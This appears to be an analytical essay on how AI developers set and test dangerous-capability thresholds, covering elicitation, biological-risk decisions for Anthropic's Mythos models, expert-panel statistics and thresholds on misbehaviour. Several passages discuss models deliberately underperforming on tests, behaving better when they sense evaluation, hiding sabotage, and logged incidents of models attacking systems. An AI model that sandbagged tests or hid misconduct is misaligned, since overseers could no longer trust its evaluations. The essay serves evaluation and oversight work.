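On elicitation, OpenAI says that it measures "the full extent of model capabilities". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. It also describes a plan to combine "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources, with less frequent but more rigorous "Deep Dives". This division is sensible because the scalable tests can cover every release under the same conditions, while the deep dives can supply the safety margin.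 OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the company will check that the scalable tests measure the right things.

OpenAI has a separate rule for models that deliberately underperform. The company will either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or use a conservative upper bound. One way to calculate such a bound is to count every suspicious failure as a success. If a model solves 42 of 100 tasks and shows signs of deliberately failing another 12, its upper bound is 54%, which exceeds a 50% threshold. The method works only if testers can spot most of the deliberate failures.

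Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* builds in a margin through early warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold that a model should reach before it reaches the dangerous level. The threshold has to be low enough to allow for progress before the next test. The company also aims to give models suitable harnesses and other aids, so that the tests cover the systems people are likely to build with the models.

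### Who has to prove what

A threshold can require action once someone has shown that a model exceeds it, or as soon as no one can show that the model is below it. The two rules lead to different decisions when the evidence is unclear, and companies have used both.

In August 2026, OpenAI took the more cautious approach with Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. When a developer has to rule a capability out, poor elicitation no longer works in its favour, because a weak test doesn't rule much out.

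Anthropic has treated CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, in much the same way. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons that already exist. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model has crossed this threshold, and that it applies the corresponding safeguards anyway.

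The developer affirmatively found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but still restricted access to some advanced biology, as it had with Mythos 5. The restriction serves as a safety margin because it would reduce the harm if the finding were wrong.

### How Anthropic tests for the higher threshold

Anthropic's tests for Mythos 5.1 combined fixed and realistic conditions. For several of them, testers used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. This made elicitation stronger but not perfect, since the helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed. Removing safeguards can also change a model in other ways, and Anthropic suspects that this version may have judged its own plans less accurately than the ordinary one.

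The automated tests had cutoff scores set in advance. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic considered a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, the cutoff was the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. These results concern known weapons, and Anthropic took them as evidence that the model may have crossed CB-1.

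A change to the Virology Capabilities Test shows how much a fixed procedure matters for comparing models. Anthropic updated the test to support newer models' reasoning settings, and two models changed places. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter for the risk, which is reasonable when both scores are so far above the threshold. If the threshold had been 0.57, the update would have reversed the result for both models.

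The decision about CB-2 depended more on people. Experts in biology and chemistry developed dangerous scenarios with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The median rating in biology was 2. Two chemists compared the help to that of a knowledgeable expert, but a third rated it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

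The threshold concerns what a capable team could get from the model, so averaging those chemists' ratings is the wrong way to summarize them. The third chemist may have been worse at getting help from the model. The highest rating is more relevant, though one generous rater could make it misleading.

A small panel can also miss an ability that only some users can bring out. Suppose that one capable user in ten could get help rated 4 from the model. The chance that none of three experts would do so is 0.9³, or 73%. The chance is still 35% with ten experts, and it takes 29 experts to reduce it below 5%.

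*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably hadn't crossed CB-2, but points out that the decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although the company had given outside testers a similar version to examine for other dangers.

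The review also found possible under-elicitation. In a task on designing RNA sequences, human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and the tokens would cost about $50. The review estimates that the people had two to ten times the resources. At the pay rates it gives, $150 to $250 an hour, the labour alone would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens. The similar time limits made the test look fair, but it measured how the model compares with a person in two hours, not how much the model could do with a larger budget.

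### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Tests meant to predict what the public will experience should therefore use Fable, but a capability threshold concerns the underlying model.

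The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main findings from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams had 16 hours to complete a research exercise with Mythos 5.2, in one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model.

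These figures suggest a large benefit. If a working day has eight hours, the teams did 15 days' work in two. But the figures are estimates of what would have happened without the model, and the developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. The increase from 8.4 to 15 days is also evidence of a better model only to the extent that the tasks, teams and graders stayed comparable.

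The evidence against the model having crossed the threshold was the low quality of the reports, none of which scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant, and it exaggerated how new its minor variations were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis, but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered.

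The exercise had realistic participants, and the work was realistic in its length and openness. The subject had to be harmless, which made it less realistic, because nobody should ask teams to design a weapon to find out whether they can. The conclusion therefore depends on extrapolating from harmless research to dangerous research. A model could be better or worse at dangerous research, which involves different knowledge and more secrecy.

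The exercise may have understated what a determined team could do, because its teams reported significant problems that came from particular products and tools and not necessarily from the model. A test used for forecasting should include those problems if customers will have them too. For CB-2 they are an irrelevant difficulty, because a team with millions of dollars could build better tools. Part of Anthropic's evidence may therefore be closer to the 35% in the worked case than to the 58%.

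Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, and the low feasibility ratings support it. Even if better tools had doubled the best plan's rating, it would have been only 6 out of 10. But he objects to the method. He wants to know what higher number would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion, and he doubts that such tests will catch a sudden change in advance.

### Why a sudden change could go unnoticed

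Anthropic has reached each recent decision partly by comparing a model with its predecessor. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic called its CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It then described Mythos 5.1 as a modest improvement on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Several modest improvements on a model that was already hard to judge could add up to a model that crosses the threshold.

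Comparing with a fixed year should prevent this, but only if testers do it each time. They could also give the same exercise to new teams with each model, which would make gradual change easier to see.

Sudden change is harder to detect because a dangerous project has many steps, and one missing skill can stop it. Suppose a project has five steps, and a model succeeds 95% of the time at each of four steps but only 10% at the fifth. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole project about 8% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.10). If the next model reaches 90% on the weak step, the average score for the five steps rises from 78% to 94%, but the success rate for the whole project rises from 8% to 73%.

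Anthropic accepts that its models are strong in many ways, and its case for CB-2 relies on a few weaknesses, such as poor judgement and a lack of new ideas. Anthropic could build a better warning system by testing each weakness separately and stating in advance how much improvement would undermine the case. It wouldn't need a single number for the whole threshold.

The missing skill might also come from outside the model. Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' usual failures. A team could have a second model or a hired expert criticize the first model's plans. The danger could then rise sharply without a new release, so a developer should repeat its tests when people discover a much better way to use an existing model.

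A threshold set in advance is only as useful as the test it applies to. Anthropic defined levels of concern for a test in which models design DNA fragments that evade safety screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, which is below even the lower level. But Anthropic plans to drop the test because its scoring can reject valid designs and accept ones that wouldn't work. Keeping the test would make scores comparable from year to year, but those scores would have little to do with the danger.

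People can also disagree about a numerical threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation is plausibly responsible for much of it. If computing and algorithms normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold (9²) improvement. This measure is highly authentic because it concerns the company's real work, but Anthropic has to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and computing. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. He cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic cautions that faster researchers don't necessarily mean proportionally faster progress. Even so, with an estimate so close to 2, the result depends largely on who has the burden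 of proof.

### Thresholds on misbehaviour

One sound demonstration is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold for a dangerous ability, but it usually isn't enough for misbehaviour, because almost any model will do something wrong if a tester tries for long enough. A threshold for misbehaviour should depend on how often the model misbehaves in the situations where it will be used, and how much harm results.

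The situations a test should mirror depend on what people let the model do. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. A model could cross this threshold without changing if a company let it control more of the company's systems.

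Capability tests still help because a model that can't hide sabotage is less dangerous, even if it is inclined to commit it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case for low risk first on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, then on claims about how the models tend to behave and how well the company's safeguards would limit harm. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow and that evaluation awareness could be more common than Anthropic believes.

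Vishwarupe and colleagues work out which safety claims still hold if a model behaves differently in tests. A claim that the model can do something under the tested conditions still holds. A claim about how often a behaviour occurs becomes weaker. A claim that a behaviour stays below a limit is the most fragile if the model could suppress that behaviour, because the truth may be the reverse of what the test suggests.

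A safety margin can compensate for only a limited gap between the rates of misbehaviour in tests and in real use. Let L be the highest acceptable rate in real use, and s the largest amount by which that rate might exceed the rate in tests. The rate in tests must be no higher than L − s. If the limit is 10% and the gap might be as large as 8 percentage points, the developer should accept no more than 2% in tests. If the gap might be as large as 20 points, L − s is negative, and even a test rate of zero would be insufficient. The developer would need more convincing tests, or evidence from monitored use.

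If a test provokes misbehaviour more often than it occurs in real use, the rate in the test is an upper bound on the real one. A model that stays below the safety limit under provocation should therefore also stay below it with ordinary users. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept such claims if the evaluation does increase the risk. The tester has to check this, because a crude provocation might make the model suspicious and better behaved. The check is impossible when a task exists only as a test, because there is no real use to compare it with.

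Rare events need a different approach, because tests seldom contain enough of them to compare with a limit. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that self-driving cars need hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in severe outcomes. One study of Waymo's driverless cars covered 7.14 million miles. The paper also warns against comparing companies by their number of reported crashes, because a company whose cars drive more, or on harder roads, has more opportunities to crash.

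The same problem affects Anthropic's search for incidents like those in its cybersecurity exercises. Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts it searched gives a rate of about one in 120 million. This rate is a poor measure of the models' tendencies, because most of those transcripts gave them no opportunity to attack a real system. The earlier figure of one in 23,500, from runs in which a model could have reached the internet, is much closer to the rate a developer needs.

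For severe misconduct, a developer may do better to base a threshold on events rather than rates. It could commit to pausing a type of use after a single confirmed case, as airlines may ground an aircraft type before anyone can calculate how often the fault occurs. This rule works only if the developer finds the cases. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August.
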